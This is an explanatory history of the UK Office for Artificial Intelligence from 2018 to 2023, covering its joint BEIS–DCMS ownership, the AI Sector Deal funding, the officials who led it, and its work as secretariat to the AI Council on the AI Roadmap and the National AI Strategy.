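# The UK Office for Artificial Intelligence, 2018 to 2023

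## Why was the Office for AI created, and what was it asked to do?

The Office for Artificial Intelligence was a small team of British civil servants that worked on AI policy from 2018 to 2023. Two departments owned it jointly: BEIS, the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, and DCMS, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Ministers set it up to carry out the AI Sector Deal, an agreement of April 2018 in which government, companies and universities pledged support for the country's AI industry. The Office also served as secretariat to the AI Council, a committee of outside experts, and later worked on the National AI Strategy and on plans for AI regulation. In February 2023 the government broke up BEIS, took digital policy away from DCMS and created a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Office moved there and became part of its AI Policy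 Directorate, according to the UK government's *Office for Artificial Intelligence* web page.

### Two departments with a claim on AI

A British government department is what most countries call a ministry. Its head is a secretary of state, a politician who normally sits in the cabinet. Junior ministers, also politicians, each take a share of the department's work, and the more senior of them are called ministers of state. In 2018 the two junior ministers whose work most involved AI were Sam Gyimah, who covered universities, science, research and innovation, and Margot James, who covered digital and the creative industries.

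Career civil servants work under the ministers and stay when governments change. The top official in a department is the permanent secretary, followed by directors general, directors and deputy directors. A deputy director usually runs one team or policy area. A deputy director headed the Office, so it was one team among many in either department, and its head ranked three grades below the permanent secretary.

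BEIS was responsible for business, energy and science. It led on the Industrial Strategy, the government's plan for raising productivity, and sponsored the public bodies that fund most university research. DCMS's traditional core was museums, broadcasting and sport, but it also covered telecoms, data protection and policy towards technology companies. It had added "Digital" to its name only in July 2017.

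BEIS and DCMS both had AI in their portfolios from the start. BEIS's Industrial Strategy green paper of January 2017 identified AI as a major opportunity, and two months later, in its Digital Strategy, DCMS announced an independent review of the AI industry. The review came out that October, and officials expected it to inform policy in both departments. Both secretaries of state welcomed it in the UK government's press release, *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017). Karen Bradley, at DCMS, talked about Britain as a place to start a digital business, and Greg Clark, at BEIS, about a deal with the sector.

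The most likely reason for joint ownership is that neither department could have done the job alone. A plan for AI needed research grants and doctoral places, which ran through bodies that BEIS sponsored, and it needed broadband, 5G and data-sharing law, which were DCMS's responsibility. A team in one department would have spent much of its time making requests to the other.

### From the review to the Sector Deal

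The 2017 review was led by Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, then chief executive of BenevolentTech, the technology arm of BenevolentAI. On 15 October 2017 they published *Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK*, which made 18 recommendations on data, skills, research and the uptake of AI. Pesenti called the proposals "deliberately specific", and many were. The UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) lists an industry-funded master's programme with a first cohort of 300 students and at least 200 additional PhD places. It also lists a wider role as the national institute for AI for the Alan Turing Institute, a data science centre founded by five universities.

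Hall and Pesenti also wanted government to work with industry and experts to set up an AI Council, which would help coordinate and grow AI in the UK. They recommended a programme to prepare the public sector for AI, drawing on the Government Digital Service, the central team responsible for online public services, and on data experts in other departments. None of their 18 recommendations was for a government office for AI.

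That idea came from the government six weeks later, in the *Industrial Strategy White Paper*, a formal statement of policy published on 27 November 2017. The paper mainly addressed productivity, because output per hour worked had been weak since the financial crisis and Britain lagged behind its competitors. As part of its response, it set four "Grand Challenges", long-term aims based on changes that ministers expected to reshape the world economy. They covered clean growth, the future of mobility, an ageing society, and AI and data.

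The government listed four priorities under the AI and Data Grand Challenge: making the country a global centre for AI, helping sectors raise their productivity with AI, leading the world in safe and ethical use of data, and teaching people the skills for future jobs. The promise of a "new government Office for AI" appears under the productivity priority. Ministers presented the office as support for the AI Council, which suggests a practical motive. Hall and Pesenti had asked for a committee of busy outsiders, and such a committee needs full-time officials to get anything done.

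The white paper also contains the first outline of the Office's work. Together with the Council, it was to champion research, stimulate demand and speed up the use of AI across the economy. It was also to make more businesses aware of what data analytics could do for them and to promote diversity in the AI workforce. The government named six sectors where this work would begin: cybersecurity, life sciences, construction, manufacturing, energy and agricultural technology. For public services, the Office would work with the GovTech Catalyst, a new scheme to connect technology firms with public bodies that had problems to solve.

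Estimates of what AI could add to the economy varied widely. The October press release put the figure at £630 billion. In the white paper the government cited an estimate of £232 billion by 2030, and the following April it gave a figure of £200 billion, or 10% of GDP, by the same year, which it credited to the accountancy firm PwC. Ministers could not have used estimates this far apart to judge how large an effort AI deserved. But all of them predicted a gain, and that seems to have been enough for a government worried about productivity.

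Recruitment began early in 2018. Computer Weekly's *Government bulks up on AI personnel* reported that DCMS and BEIS were setting up a joint Office and looking together for a deputy director to run it. So the two departments had decided to own the Office jointly before there was a Sector Deal to implement.

The Deal followed on 26 April 2018. Sector Deals were partnerships between government and a particular industry, meant to raise that industry's productivity. AI was among the first four sectors to get one, along with life sciences, construction and the automotive industry. Clark and Matt Hancock, who had replaced Bradley at DCMS, signed the foreword to the *AI Sector Deal*. Hall and Pesenti signed it too, although Pesenti was by then Facebook's vice president of AI.

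Some of their recommendations had changed. The first master's cohort fell from 300 students to 200, but the commitment on doctorates grew. The government now planned to build towards 200 additional studentships a year by 2020 to 2021, and to support at least 1,000 PhD places at any one time by 2025.

### The money

The Deal was worth up to £0.95 billion. Up to £603 million was newly allocated funding from government, industry and universities. Up to £342 million, more than a third of the total, came from existing budgets. James rounded the total to "almost £1billion" in *Margot James' statement on AI Sector Deal*, and the rounded figure remained in use.

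The total excluded £250 million for connected and autonomous vehicles. It also excluded the £1.7 billion that the government had so far announced for the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund, a research fund in which AI companies could compete for money alongside companies from many other sectors.

The individual commitments in the Deal give a better idea of where support was going:

| Purpose | Public money | Industry money |
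|---|---|---|
| Research on data science and AI, through the engineering and physical sciences research council | £300 million | none stated |
| Centres for doctoral training, including AI studentships | £100 million | about £60 million |
| Robotics and AI for extreme environments, such as offshore and nuclear energy | £93 million | £69 million |
| AI in services such as law and insurance | up to £20 million | up to £12 million |
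| GovTech Fund for new technology in public services | £20 million | none stated |

Research councils and competitive funds awarded much of this money under their own rules. The government set no budget for the Office in the Deal. The Office's officials were to make sure that other organisations kept their promises, which is harder to do from a deputy director's rank than handing out grants.

### The remit

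In the Sector Deal, the government described the Office as a "delivery body" that would implement both the Deal and the government's "overarching strategy for AI". The first task was fairly clear, since the Deal was a published list of commitments. The second was less clear because no single AI strategy existed in April 2018. Elsewhere in the Deal, the government expected the Office to work with the AI Council to "create and deliver" one, but the National AI Strategy did not appear until 2021.

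One of the Office's early jobs was to agree an implementation plan for each section of the Deal, with measures of success. These measures mattered more for the section on data than for the section on people, which already had numerical targets that anyone could check, such as 1,000 PhD students by 2025. The data section had almost no numbers. It committed the government to publishing more high-quality public data and to "explore" ways for organisations to share private data safely. Without agreed measures, nobody could later judge whether the government had kept these promises.

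The Office also had duties towards the devolved administrations, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which run matters such as education and health. The commitment was to ensure that their views "are represented in the AI community through engagement with the new Office for AI". This loosely worded commitment gave the three governments a team in London to talk to, but no seat on any board or committee and no say over spending.

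The Office was to review progress regularly, report to the AI Council and face "challenge sessions" with ministers. The civil servants in charge of the Industrial Strategy would question its timetable and its measures of success. An annual review was due in the first quarter of 2019. The Deal was somewhat unclear about who would oversee implementation. It made the Office responsible for both carrying out the work and overseeing it, then gave the Council an oversight role as well. Because the Office oversaw its own work, it depended on others to press it, but the Council was a committee of volunteers whose papers the Office would help prepare.

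Work had started before the structure was complete. On 27 June 2018, Gyimah and James (2018) told the chairman of a House of Lords committee on AI that a "rapidly growing team" had already delivered the Sector Deal, begun planning for data sharing and worked on the master's programme. If this team became the Office, as seems likely, the officials who had to carry out the Deal had also helped to put it together. The ministers wanted the team to be a hub for AI expertise across government, a wider ambition than implementing one agreement.

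The remit did widen. A Budget soon afterwards launched a review of where AI could do most good across government, and James, in *Margot James speech at the Government Innovation Conference*, said that the Office would lead it with the Government Digital Service. In the UK government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On*, the account of the Office's purpose begins with overseeing the whole AI and Data Grand Challenge and puts the Deal's commitments second. The Office's own description, which IAB UK's *Office for Artificial Intelligence* page reproduces for members of that advertising trade body, divides the work under three headings:

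- **Society** meant making sure that AI works for people, and took in ethics, governance and the future of work.
- **Demand and uptake** meant supporting the adoption of AI across sectors, partly through "Missions", which were specific targets under the Grand Challenges. The first AI mission was to use data and AI to transform the prevention, early diagnosis and treatment of chronic diseases by 2030.
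- **Foundations** meant the conditions for building and using AI, namely skills, data, investment and leadership.

Most of the Sector Deal belongs under the second and third headings. The first is broader than anything the government had asked of the Office in the Deal.

The Office never had the power to regulate, although its name resembles those of some British regulators. Ofgem, for example, is formally the Office of Gas and Electricity Markets, and it regulates energy companies under powers from Parliament. The Office for AI was a policy and delivery team inside two departments, and ministers never asked it to license products, inspect companies or impose fines. Those powers stayed with existing regulators, and in the white paper the government offered them a £10 million fund to develop new approaches to emerging technologies. The Office's role was to advise, and in 2018 it was one of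 two bodies supporting a group of ministers who were looking for areas where regulation needed to adapt, according to WiredGov's *Government’s response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018).

### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

People easily confuse the Office with the other body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Ministers announced both in November 2017 and were hiring for both early in 2018. The Centre was to cost £9 million. Its job was to review how the country governed data and AI and to advise the government on keeping their use safe and ethical. The UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018) explains that ministers wanted society to keep pace with rapid developments in data-driven technology.

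The Centre had its own chair, Roger Taylor, and gave ministers independent expert advice, which they could accept or ignore. The Office consisted of officials who worked for those ministers and carried out their decisions. For example, the Centre might study whether a bank should let an algorithm refuse loans, while the Office was responsible for getting more banks to use AI.

In practice, the division of work between the Office and the Centre was less clear, and data trusts are the best example. These were proposed legal frameworks that would let organisations share data while fixing each party's rights and duties. The white paper gave the Centre the job of exploring them. By June 2018, Gyimah and James were crediting their AI team with research and planning on data trusts, and in its formal reply to the Lords committee the UK government said that the Office, the Centre and the AI Council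 would create them together. The Office also put ethics and governance, the Centre's whole purpose, first in its later account of its own work.

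## Who ran the Office, and how did it answer to two departments?

### The head of the Office

BEIS and DCMS jointly advertised for a head of the Office early in 2018, at a salary of £65,000 to £80,000, according to Computer Weekly. In May the government appointed Sana Khareghani, whom Research Professional News described as a civil servant and computer scientist. Her first tasks were the implementation plans and measures of progress that the Sector Deal required.

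Khareghani had come to government from industry, with a degree in computer science and an MBA from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to CogX's *Sana Khareghani*, a speaker profile from a London technology festival, she worked as a software engineer in large companies and start-ups, then as a management consultant to senior officials in North America, Europe and the Middle East. Champions Speakers Agency's *Sana Khareghani* dates her first software job to 2001 and her move to the consultancy Booz & Company to 2007. In 2013 she became a senior adviser on strategic change at the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. She therefore had about five years' experience of how departments deal with one another before she took a job that reported to two of them.

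Sana Khareghani ran the Office for about four years. She was still its head on 9 September 2021, when she updated the AI Council on the Office's work, according to the Council's minutes (2021). On 25 May 2022 Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer who had chaired the Lords committee on AI, called her the Office's "outgoing director" in a debate recorded in Hansard (2022), the official report of Parliament. Strictly, she was a deputy director. She had not attended the Council's meeting a month earlier, so she may already have left by then, or she may just have missed it. In March 2023 she said in Global Government Forum's *Innovation 2023 five minutes with… Sana Khareghani* (2023) that she had returned to industry. She later became a professor of practice at King's College London and AI policy lead for a £35 million research programme, according to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Sana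 Khareghani*.

Who took over is less clear. Lizzie Greenhalgh attended the AI Council's meeting on 28 April 2022 as DCMS's deputy director for digital regulation and AI (AI Council, 2022). She had a similar DCMS title on the attendance list for 27 September, but further down those minutes the secretariat called her "Deputy Director for the Office for AI" (AI Council, 2022). Khareghani had held that rank, so Greenhalgh may have been running the Office by then, though the minutes do not call her its head.

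The next person clearly described as leading the Office is Sam Cannicott, a former deputy director at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Centre for Science and Policy's *Sam Cannicott*, a profile from a Cambridge University policy network, dates from after the AI regulation white paper of March 2023. It lists him as a deputy director in the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), where he also covered wider digital regulation. Minutes from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2022) list him as its own staff on 25 October 2022, so he cannot have followed Khareghani directly. He attended the Centre's advisory board as an official of the Office on 20 June 2023 (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2023). The Office therefore has no documented head for at least five months of 2022. UK Parliament's *Lizzie Greenhalgh* gives Greenhalgh's post in December 2023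 as DSIT's deputy director of AI regulation.

### The directors above the head

Two directors, one in each department, sat above the head of the Office and shared responsibility for it alongside other work. At BEIS, Rannia Leontaridi was Director of Business Growth and co-director of the Office, according to CogX's *Dr. Rannia Leontaridi OBE, FRSA*. Gemma Peck seems to have held the same post later, as her title at the September 2022 AI Council meeting was "Director, Business Growth and OAI" (Office for AI).

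At DCMS, the director for digital and technology policy was responsible for the Office. Lorna Gratton held that post when she gave evidence to Parliament on 14 October 2020, according to the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* (2020). Clement-Jones, who questioned her, said that she had taken over in May from Gila Sacks, who had left for NHS Test and Trace, the pandemic contact-tracing service. He also called Gratton "co-head" of the Office, and she did not correct him. Blake Bower held the DCMS post by April 2022. He had helped to develop the National AI Strategy, according to *Blake Bower*, a profile by IBM, which he joined in 2024.

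| Director | Department | Post | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rannia Leontaridi | BEIS | Director of Business Growth, co-director of the Office | Dates unclear, probably before Peck |
| Gemma Peck | BEIS | Director, Business Growth and the Office | In post September 2022 |
| Gila Sacks | DCMS | Gratton's predecessor | Until about May 2020 |
| Lorna Gratton | DCMS | Director, digital and technology policy | From May 2020 |
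| Blake Bower | DCMS, then DSIT | Director, digital and technology policy | By April 2022, until at least June 2023 |

People used these titles loosely. Leontaridi's profile calls her both co-director and head of the Office, probably for a period when Khareghani was head. An outsider could have met three people, in two departments, who were each in some sense in charge. Khareghani handled the day-to-day work, and AI was one part of each director's wide portfolio.

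Bower is the only one of the five known to have kept the responsibility after the merger of February 2023. He attended the AI Council's April meeting with the same job title in DSIT, and its last meeting in June, where a deputy director, Daisy McGregor, was also listed (AI Council, 2023).

### Deputies, staff and money

The head had several deputies, who seem to have divided the work by subject. In September 2021 a "Deputy Head (Strategy)" presented the forthcoming National AI Strategy to the AI Council. Iarla Kilbane-Dawe, who had run the European Space Agency's AI laboratory at Frascati in Italy, was deputy head for international policy, the AI Council and engagement, according to the OECD's *Iarla Kilbane-Dawe*. Nick Swanson was a deputy head by 25 January 2022, when he explained the planned white paper on AI governance to the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation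 (2022). Jill Carman was a deputy head in September 2022 and reported to the Council on delivery of the strategy.

No figure for the Office's total staff is public. It had at least six officials in September 2021, when six, including Khareghani, attended an AI Council meeting. Three attended in April 2022, not counting Bower and Greenhalgh, who came under DCMS titles. Attendance is a poor guide to the Office's size, and the drop doesn't prove that the team was shrinking, because officials with no business at a meeting had no reason to attend. In February 2024, a minister said the AI Policy Directorate and the AI Safety Institute together had roughly 200 officials (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). But that was after the merger, and the institute had not existed while the Office was a joint unit.

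The Office also had an outside adviser, Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of the AI company DeepMind. The UK government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021) names him as "Advisor to the Office for AI", alongside Tabitha Goldstaub, who chaired the AI Council, and Dame Wendy Hall, its champion for skills. It is unclear what he advised on or how often. DeepMind had other links with the Office's work. It helped to pay for master's students under the Sector Deal, and one of its executives, Lila Ibrahim, sat on the Council. Google had owned DeepMind since 2014, so the Office was taking advice from the head of a business with a large stake in government policy on AI.

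There is equally little public information about the budget. In January 2022, BEIS received a written question about the size and source of the Office's budget for 2022 to 2023. George Freeman, then the science minister, gave no figure in his reply on 13 January. He wrote that the budget would be set through "departmental business planning processes, which are ongoing" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). In business planning, a department divides its yearly money among its teams, so the Office was still competing with other teams for funds less than three months before the financial year began. Freeman did not explain how BEIS and DCMS would split the cost.

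One figure survives for money that the Office gave out. In the May 2022 debate, Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, replying for the government, said that the Office had provided more than £1 million for two research projects, one on data trusts and one on data justice. According to Hansard's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)* (2022), he named the Alan Turing Institute, the Open Data Institute and a Cambridge University project on data trusts among the partners. The sum is tiny beside the Sector Deal's £0.95 billion. Most AI spending went through other bodies, even where the Office was involved. For example, Parkinson credited the Office and the Office for Students, which regulates English universities, with funding 2,500 places on postgraduate conversion courses.

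### Two lines of accountability

Freeman's answer is also the clearest statement of how the Office fitted into government. He described it as "reporting to directors in both BEIS and DCMS" and as accountable to both secretaries of state. The head of the Office so answered to a director in each department, and each director answered, through a director general and a permanent secretary, to that department's secretary of state. If the two secretaries of state had disagreed about AI, no official or junior minister in either department could have settled it. They would have had to agree between themselves or take the matter to Cabinet colleagues or the prime minister.

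Some decisions went through both departments. Both secretaries of state confirmed the chair and members of the Council, according to the UK government's *AI Council* page. The government replied to the first Lords report on AI in the names of BEIS, DCMS and the Office, but the business secretary alone presented that reply, BEIS's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), to Parliament. By the time of the second reply, in February 2021, DCMS had taken over the lead. Its digital minister presented the paper and signed the covering letter with the science minister at BEIS.

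It is unclear whether ministers ever held the "challenge sessions" planned in the Sector Deal. The government did not mention them in its 2021 account of the Deal's achievements, but that account listed programmes and grants, so internal meetings were unlikely to appear in it. Ministers did talk to each other about AI. Amanda Solloway, the science minister in 2020, told the Lords that she and her DCMS counterpart met "on a very regular basis".

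In a 2023 interview with Global Government Forum, Khareghani complained that the civil service has many layers and a formula for getting things done that is sometimes "more complex than it needs to be", even when everyone agrees on the solution. She was talking about the civil service in general and did not blame joint ownership, though the Office did have to work through the layers of two departments.

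### Did the departments divide the work?

The Office was jointly owned, but it seemed to work as two separate teams at the AI Council meeting of September 2022. Peck, from BEIS, briefed members on the new government's priorities for AI and on a £500 million fund to increase investment in growing science and technology firms. Greenhalgh, from DCMS, presented the plans for regulation. She reported that businesses and other interested groups broadly welcomed the proposals but wanted to know how regulators would coordinate and how rules without a basis in law would have any effect.

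The division fits the two departments' general roles, since BEIS dealt with business and research and DCMS with data and digital regulation. Their ministers had divided the questions in much the same way before the Lords in 2020. Solloway discussed doctoral places, fellowships and research spending, while Caroline Dinenage, the DCMS minister for digital and culture, took questions on data trusts, ethics and online harms.

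Inside the Office, the division between the two departments was less clear. In September 2021, Khareghani briefed the Council on both the National Security and Investment Act, under which BEIS would screen company takeovers, and a DCMS consultation on data law. In January 2022, Swanson, one of the Office's deputy heads, presented the work on AI governance. In April, Greenhalgh and the Head of AI Governance gave the governance update. Carman spoke about the strategy that September as deputy head of the Office, with no departmental title.

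The change may have had more to do with Khareghani's departure than with any plan to divide the work. No director from either department attended the September 2021 meeting, where she spoke for the Office. By April 2022 she had left or was about to leave. Bower attended that month's meeting and Peck attended the one in September, and Greenhalgh handled regulation at both. With no clearly identified head of the Office, senior officials from each department seem to have covered their own part of the subject. Three meetings are too few to be sure of this, and the minutes that gave Greenhalgh a DCMS title also placed her in the Office.

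### The argument over shared ownership

The fullest public discussion of these arrangements took place on 14 October 2020. The House of Lords Liaison Committee, which oversees the work of other Lords committees, was following up the AI committee's 2018 recommendations. Solloway and Dinenage gave evidence together by video, with Gratton standing in for Khareghani, who was unwell. Dinenage was a minister of state, one grade above Solloway, who was a parliamentary under-secretary.

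Clement-Jones first asked whether the government was where it wanted to be on AI strategy. The UK had no national AI strategy at the time. Solloway said "there are lots of strategies" and instead mentioned a review of foreign and defence policy, a digital strategy, a data strategy, a research road map and a strategy from UKRI, the main public funder of research.

Later Baroness Rock asked how the government itself used AI and who was in charge of it. Solloway replied that she had asked for a grid, "because I was not quite sure where everything sat cross-departmentally". The grid listed the Office as responsible for central expertise on AI policy, and the Government Digital Service and the Cabinet Office as responsible for introducing AI across government and for government's own use of data. She offered to share it with the committee. Her candid answer supported the peers' concern, because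 she was one of the two junior ministers responsible for the Office and had needed the grid to see how it fitted in.

Dinenage agreed that the grid looked complicated but called the spread of responsibility a strength. She argued from experience, as she was in her sixth government department and had been alarmed by how far departments, and even parts of them, worked in isolation. At the health department she had inherited a strategy for unpaid carers that left out children who were carers and carers who relied on welfare benefits. She brought in other departments, and seven ministers signed the final version. When Rock asked whether there should be a dedicated minister for AI, Dinenage said that if one person in one department were responsible for everything, the other departments might "slightly disengage". Clement-Jones called this the most sophisticated argument against a single AI minister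 that he had heard.

The argument is reasonable, because AI affects hospitals, schools, courts and the armed forces, and a lone minister in DCMS could not have made policy for all of them. But the carers example also supports the opposite view. One department was in charge of that strategy, and one of its ministers saw the gap and brought the others in. Dinenage also said that shared responsibility would work as long as the people involved got on, "which luckily Amanda and I do". This was a weak guarantee, because ministers change jobs often. Both of them left their posts in the September 2021 reshuffle, less than a year later.

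Gratton, who had to make the arrangement work, said that coordinating government was "always a challenge" but that departments were "joining up really well". She thought the Office was mainly valuable as a focal point, so that colleagues elsewhere knew where to go for advice. As evidence she cited the amount of guidance that government had published. But an earlier witness had told the committee that the government's guidelines on buying AI were not reaching local councils. Gratton found this "slightly disappointing" and promised to look into it. She also said that it "remains to be seen" how far central government would comply with its own guidance.

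The committee was not persuaded that coordination was working well. On 18 December 2020 it published *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*. UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020), which announced the report, listed the need for better coordination first among its conclusions. The peers praised the government for setting up a considered range of advisory bodies but wanted "more and better coordination", starting at the top.

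As a remedy, the peers proposed a Cabinet committee, a standing group of ministers from several departments that can take decisions on behalf of the whole government. It would oversee the direction of AI policy and the use of data and technology by national and local government. Its first task would be to commission and approve a five-year AI strategy, which would consider whether the existing bodies, including the Office for AI, and their remits were sufficient. The peers also wanted the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, to train other regulators in AI by July 2021, and the Office for AI to take on the new task of monitoring how many took up the training.

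The government replied in February 2021, in DCMS's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It said that responsibility for AI policy was "split across ministers" in DCMS and BEIS, while the Government Digital Service handled the use of AI within government and answered to a Cabinet Office minister. It defended the arrangement much as Dinenage had, arguing that every department needed to understand what AI could do for its own work. It neither agreed to nor ruled out the Cabinet committee, but said ministers were considering a national AI strategy that would look at governance, "including at Government Department and Cabinet committee levels". On training, it said that a working group of 32 regulators and other organisations, to which the Office belonged, would first consider what regulators needed.

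The reply did not really address the committee's proposal. Dinenage objected to a single minister because other departments might then lose interest. A Cabinet committee would have involved those departments and given them a place to settle disagreements, and the government offered no argument against one.

The government later created a high-level body with a much wider scope. In September 2021 Khareghani told the AI Council about a new National Science and Technology Council, made up of ministers and supported by its own office, which would cover AI among many other subjects. The National AI Strategy came out the same month, and in the debate of May 2022 Clement-Jones called its objectives "absolutely spot on" and thanked Khareghani and the Office for their work on it. He still wanted a mechanism for coordination "at the highest level". He said the public sector now had standards for the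 use of algorithms, but there was apparently no way to make central or local government comply with them, and the Home Office still seemed to be "a law unto itself". At the end of the debate he expressed some sympathy for Parkinson, who he said had faced "quite a tricky cross-departmental need to pull everything together".

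## What did the Office do as secretariat to the AI Council?

The AI Council had 22 members when it first met in September 2019, with Tabitha Goldstaub, co-founder of the CogX festival, as chair. The members came from companies such as DeepMind, Microsoft, Mastercard and Ocado, from universities, and from public bodies such as the BBC. A few were already close to government, including Sir Mark Walport of the research funder UKRI and Dame Patricia Hodgson of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

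Under the AI Council's terms of reference, the two secretaries of state invited the chair, and the three of them then invited the members. Members volunteered their time and served as individuals, so a member from DeepMind, for example, did not represent the company. Terms lasted up to three years, and members would normally serve no more than two terms. The work took about two days a quarter, and members could not send deputies to meetings they missed.

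The Council was non-statutory, meaning that no Act of Parliament had created it. It had no legal powers, and ministers could close it at any time.

### The secretariat's duties

A small group of the Office's civil servants formed the secretariat. They arranged meetings, wrote the minutes, coordinated papers and gave members guidance. They also decided when papers became public, because members had to keep them confidential until the secretariat formally released them. Goldstaub was the Council's main spokesperson. If a journalist wanted another member to speak for the Council, that member was to ask the secretariat for advice where possible. Members could speak to the press for themselves if they made clear that their views were not necessarily the Council's.

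Besides doing the ordinary work of a committee's staff, the Office advised on the Council's annual priorities and on which working groups to form. The groups had to keep the Office informed throughout their projects, including about likely findings and recommendations, so that government would be ready to respond. The Office and the chair also regularly reviewed the Council's membership to check that members were engaged and had the right expertise.

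The Council's choice of its first topics shows how government priorities could influence its work. Members gave their ideas in individual meetings over the summer of 2019, and in September they agreed on three themes: data, skills, and the public narrative about AI. They also discussed "a significant pull from Government" towards health, and health became the aim linking all three themes.

The AI Council heard in December 2019 that more than 500 people and organisations had answered the call to help the working groups. Progress was slow at first. By March 2020 the data group had surveyed its network about data sharing, but the answers largely repeated existing research. The skills group was about to start a project on diversity, and the third group was still refining a survey of the stories people tell about AI, according to the AI Council's minutes.

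A separate group on the legal side of data stewardship (managing data on other people's behalf) produced a report within about a year. A few Council members sat on the group with people from the Royal Society and the Law Society. The AI Council noted in September 2020 that the group's secretariat was the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI. The Council and the institute published the report jointly.

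### From overseer to adviser

The government originally planned a stronger Council. The Sector Deal of April 2018 said that the Council would "oversee and drive" the Deal's implementation and that the Office would report to it regularly. The Council's first meeting was due in the second quarter of 2018 but took place on 9 September 2019, more than 16 months after the Deal and after the date set for its first annual review.

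At that meeting members approved terms of reference that did not mention overseeing the Deal. The Council was now to advise government, share research expertise, look out for new technologies and work on public perception. The Office no longer had to report to the Council. Officials would instead attend to "provide information" for members' discussions, a weaker obligation. An advisory body can comment only on what officials choose to tell it and cannot ask them to account for a missed target, as an oversight body can.

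The Office updated the Council at every meeting from September 2020 to September 2021, usually with news about fellowships, consultations and forthcoming laws. But the minutes contain no section-by-section review of the Deal against agreed measures of success. The closest thing to one was a session in March 2021 on how to measure Britain's strength in AI, and that was mainly about future policy.

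The government seems never to have explained the change publicly. One likely reason for the change is that volunteers available for two days a quarter could not have supervised a programme as large as the Deal.

### Thirteen meetings

The terms of reference also set rules for the Council's meetings. It was to meet quarterly, twice a year outside London. Ministers from BEIS and DCMS were to attend at least once a year, and departments were to answer any recommendation by the following meeting. Minutes are available for 13 meetings:

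| Date | Ministers present | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September 2019 | Matt Warman (DCMS) | Terms of reference, first themes |
| 5 December 2019 | None | Informal workshops for the working groups |
| 9 March 2020 | Caroline Dinenage (DCMS), Amanda Solloway (BEIS) | National approach to AI |
| 11 June 2020 | None | Decision to write a Roadmap |
| 17 September 2020 | John Whittingdale (DCMS) | Draft Roadmap, data and digital strategies |
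| 3 December 2020 | Alok Sharma (BEIS) | Industrial strategy, Roadmap |
| 11 March 2021 | Oliver Dowden (DCMS) | Plans for a National AI Strategy |
| 18 May 2021 | None | Themes of the strategy |
| 9 September 2021 | None | Briefing on the strategy, the Council's future |
| 28 April 2022 | None | AI Action Plan, governance |
| 27 September 2022 | None | Regulation, delivery of the strategy |
| 26 April 2023 | Viscount Camrose (DSIT) | White paper on regulation |
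| 21 June 2023 | Chloe Smith and Viscount Camrose (DSIT) | Closure of the Council, AI safety research |

The Council kept to its quarterly timetable for two years, even though the December 2019 meeting fell during an election campaign, when officials could only listen and take notes. After September 2021 it met four times in 21 months, with gaps of about seven and a half, five and seven months. The April 2022 meeting lasted an hour, and nine members sent apologies. The Council may have held other meetings without publishing minutes, as the April 2022 minutes mention an informal discussion three weeks earlier (AI Council, 2022).

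The slowdown came just after ministers had promised, in the *National AI Strategy* (2021), to "renew and strengthen" the Council so that it could guide the strategy's delivery. Sana Khareghani's departure as head of the Office and the change of prime minister in September 2022 may have contributed, but neither explains the long gap before April 2022 very well.

Ministers from both departments attended in 2020, as the rules required. The minutes record no BEIS minister after December 2020, and no minister from any department for more than two years after March 2021. The Council never held a minuted meeting outside London. It had planned to do so in March 2020 but met in Westminster instead, and its meetings then moved online because of the pandemic.

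### The AI Roadmap

The rule about replies matters most for the *AI Roadmap*, the Council's main piece of advice. The idea came up at a meeting in June 2020, when BEIS officials presented their plans for a research and development strategy. The Office had already sent comments on the Council's behalf. Members asked how the strategy would fit with other government priorities, and agreed that they needed a vision of their own. They returned to the idea when discussing a proposed research funding agency and the economic recovery from Covid-19, and by the end of the meeting they had decided to write both a vision and a Roadmap. Officials advised them on how government might receive it, given ministers' interest in jobs, growth and regional inequality.

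The Roadmap drew on more than 50 meetings with people who worked in AI. In December 2020, before publication, the AI Council heard that the Roadmap was already influencing policy. The Office published it on its own web channel on 6 January 2021, and the Office for Artificial Intelligence's *AI Roadmap* (2021) announcement called it an independent report.

The AI Council's *AI Roadmap* made 16 recommendations on research, skills, data and adoption, drawing on more than 100 outside experts. It called above all for a National AI Strategy, with more investment for a decade and beyond, and noted that Germany had committed €3.1 billion to its own strategy up to 2025. The Council stressed that the Roadmap was "not a draft strategy", because government would have to choose the priorities and set the timetable.

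The government accepted the main request in time for the next meeting. On 11 March 2021 Oliver Dowden, the culture secretary, announced that there would be a National AI Strategy that year, and he told the AI Council later the same day (AI Council, 2021). The minutes contain no reply to the 16 individual recommendations, so the government only partly followed its own rule.

The Council then helped to gather evidence for the strategy. Its members led round tables in the spring, and it planned an online survey with the Alan Turing Institute. In late May, *AI Council's National AI Strategy Ecosystem Survey* (2021), a notice from the trade body techUK, invited people who researched, built or used AI to say what the strategy should contain. The survey received more than 400 responses, and a summary appeared in the week of the September meeting.

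At that meeting, on 9 September, the Office briefed the AI Council on the strategy's ten-year vision, its three main aims and the actions under each. Members discussed its timing, its overall message and how it would fit with the Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets. They also discussed how the Council could help deliver it. The government published the strategy 13 days later, on 22 September. That left little time for major changes, so the Council probably had more influence through the Roadmap and the discussions in the spring.

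The strategy's list of key actions covers most of the Roadmap's subjects:

| What the Roadmap recommended | Closest item among the strategy's key actions |
|---|---|
| More public investment in AI and access to top talent | A national research and innovation programme, new visa routes |
| Long-term funding and regional investment for the Turing Institute | None |
| A ten-year programme of advanced skills | Continuing existing PhDs, master's degrees and conversion courses |
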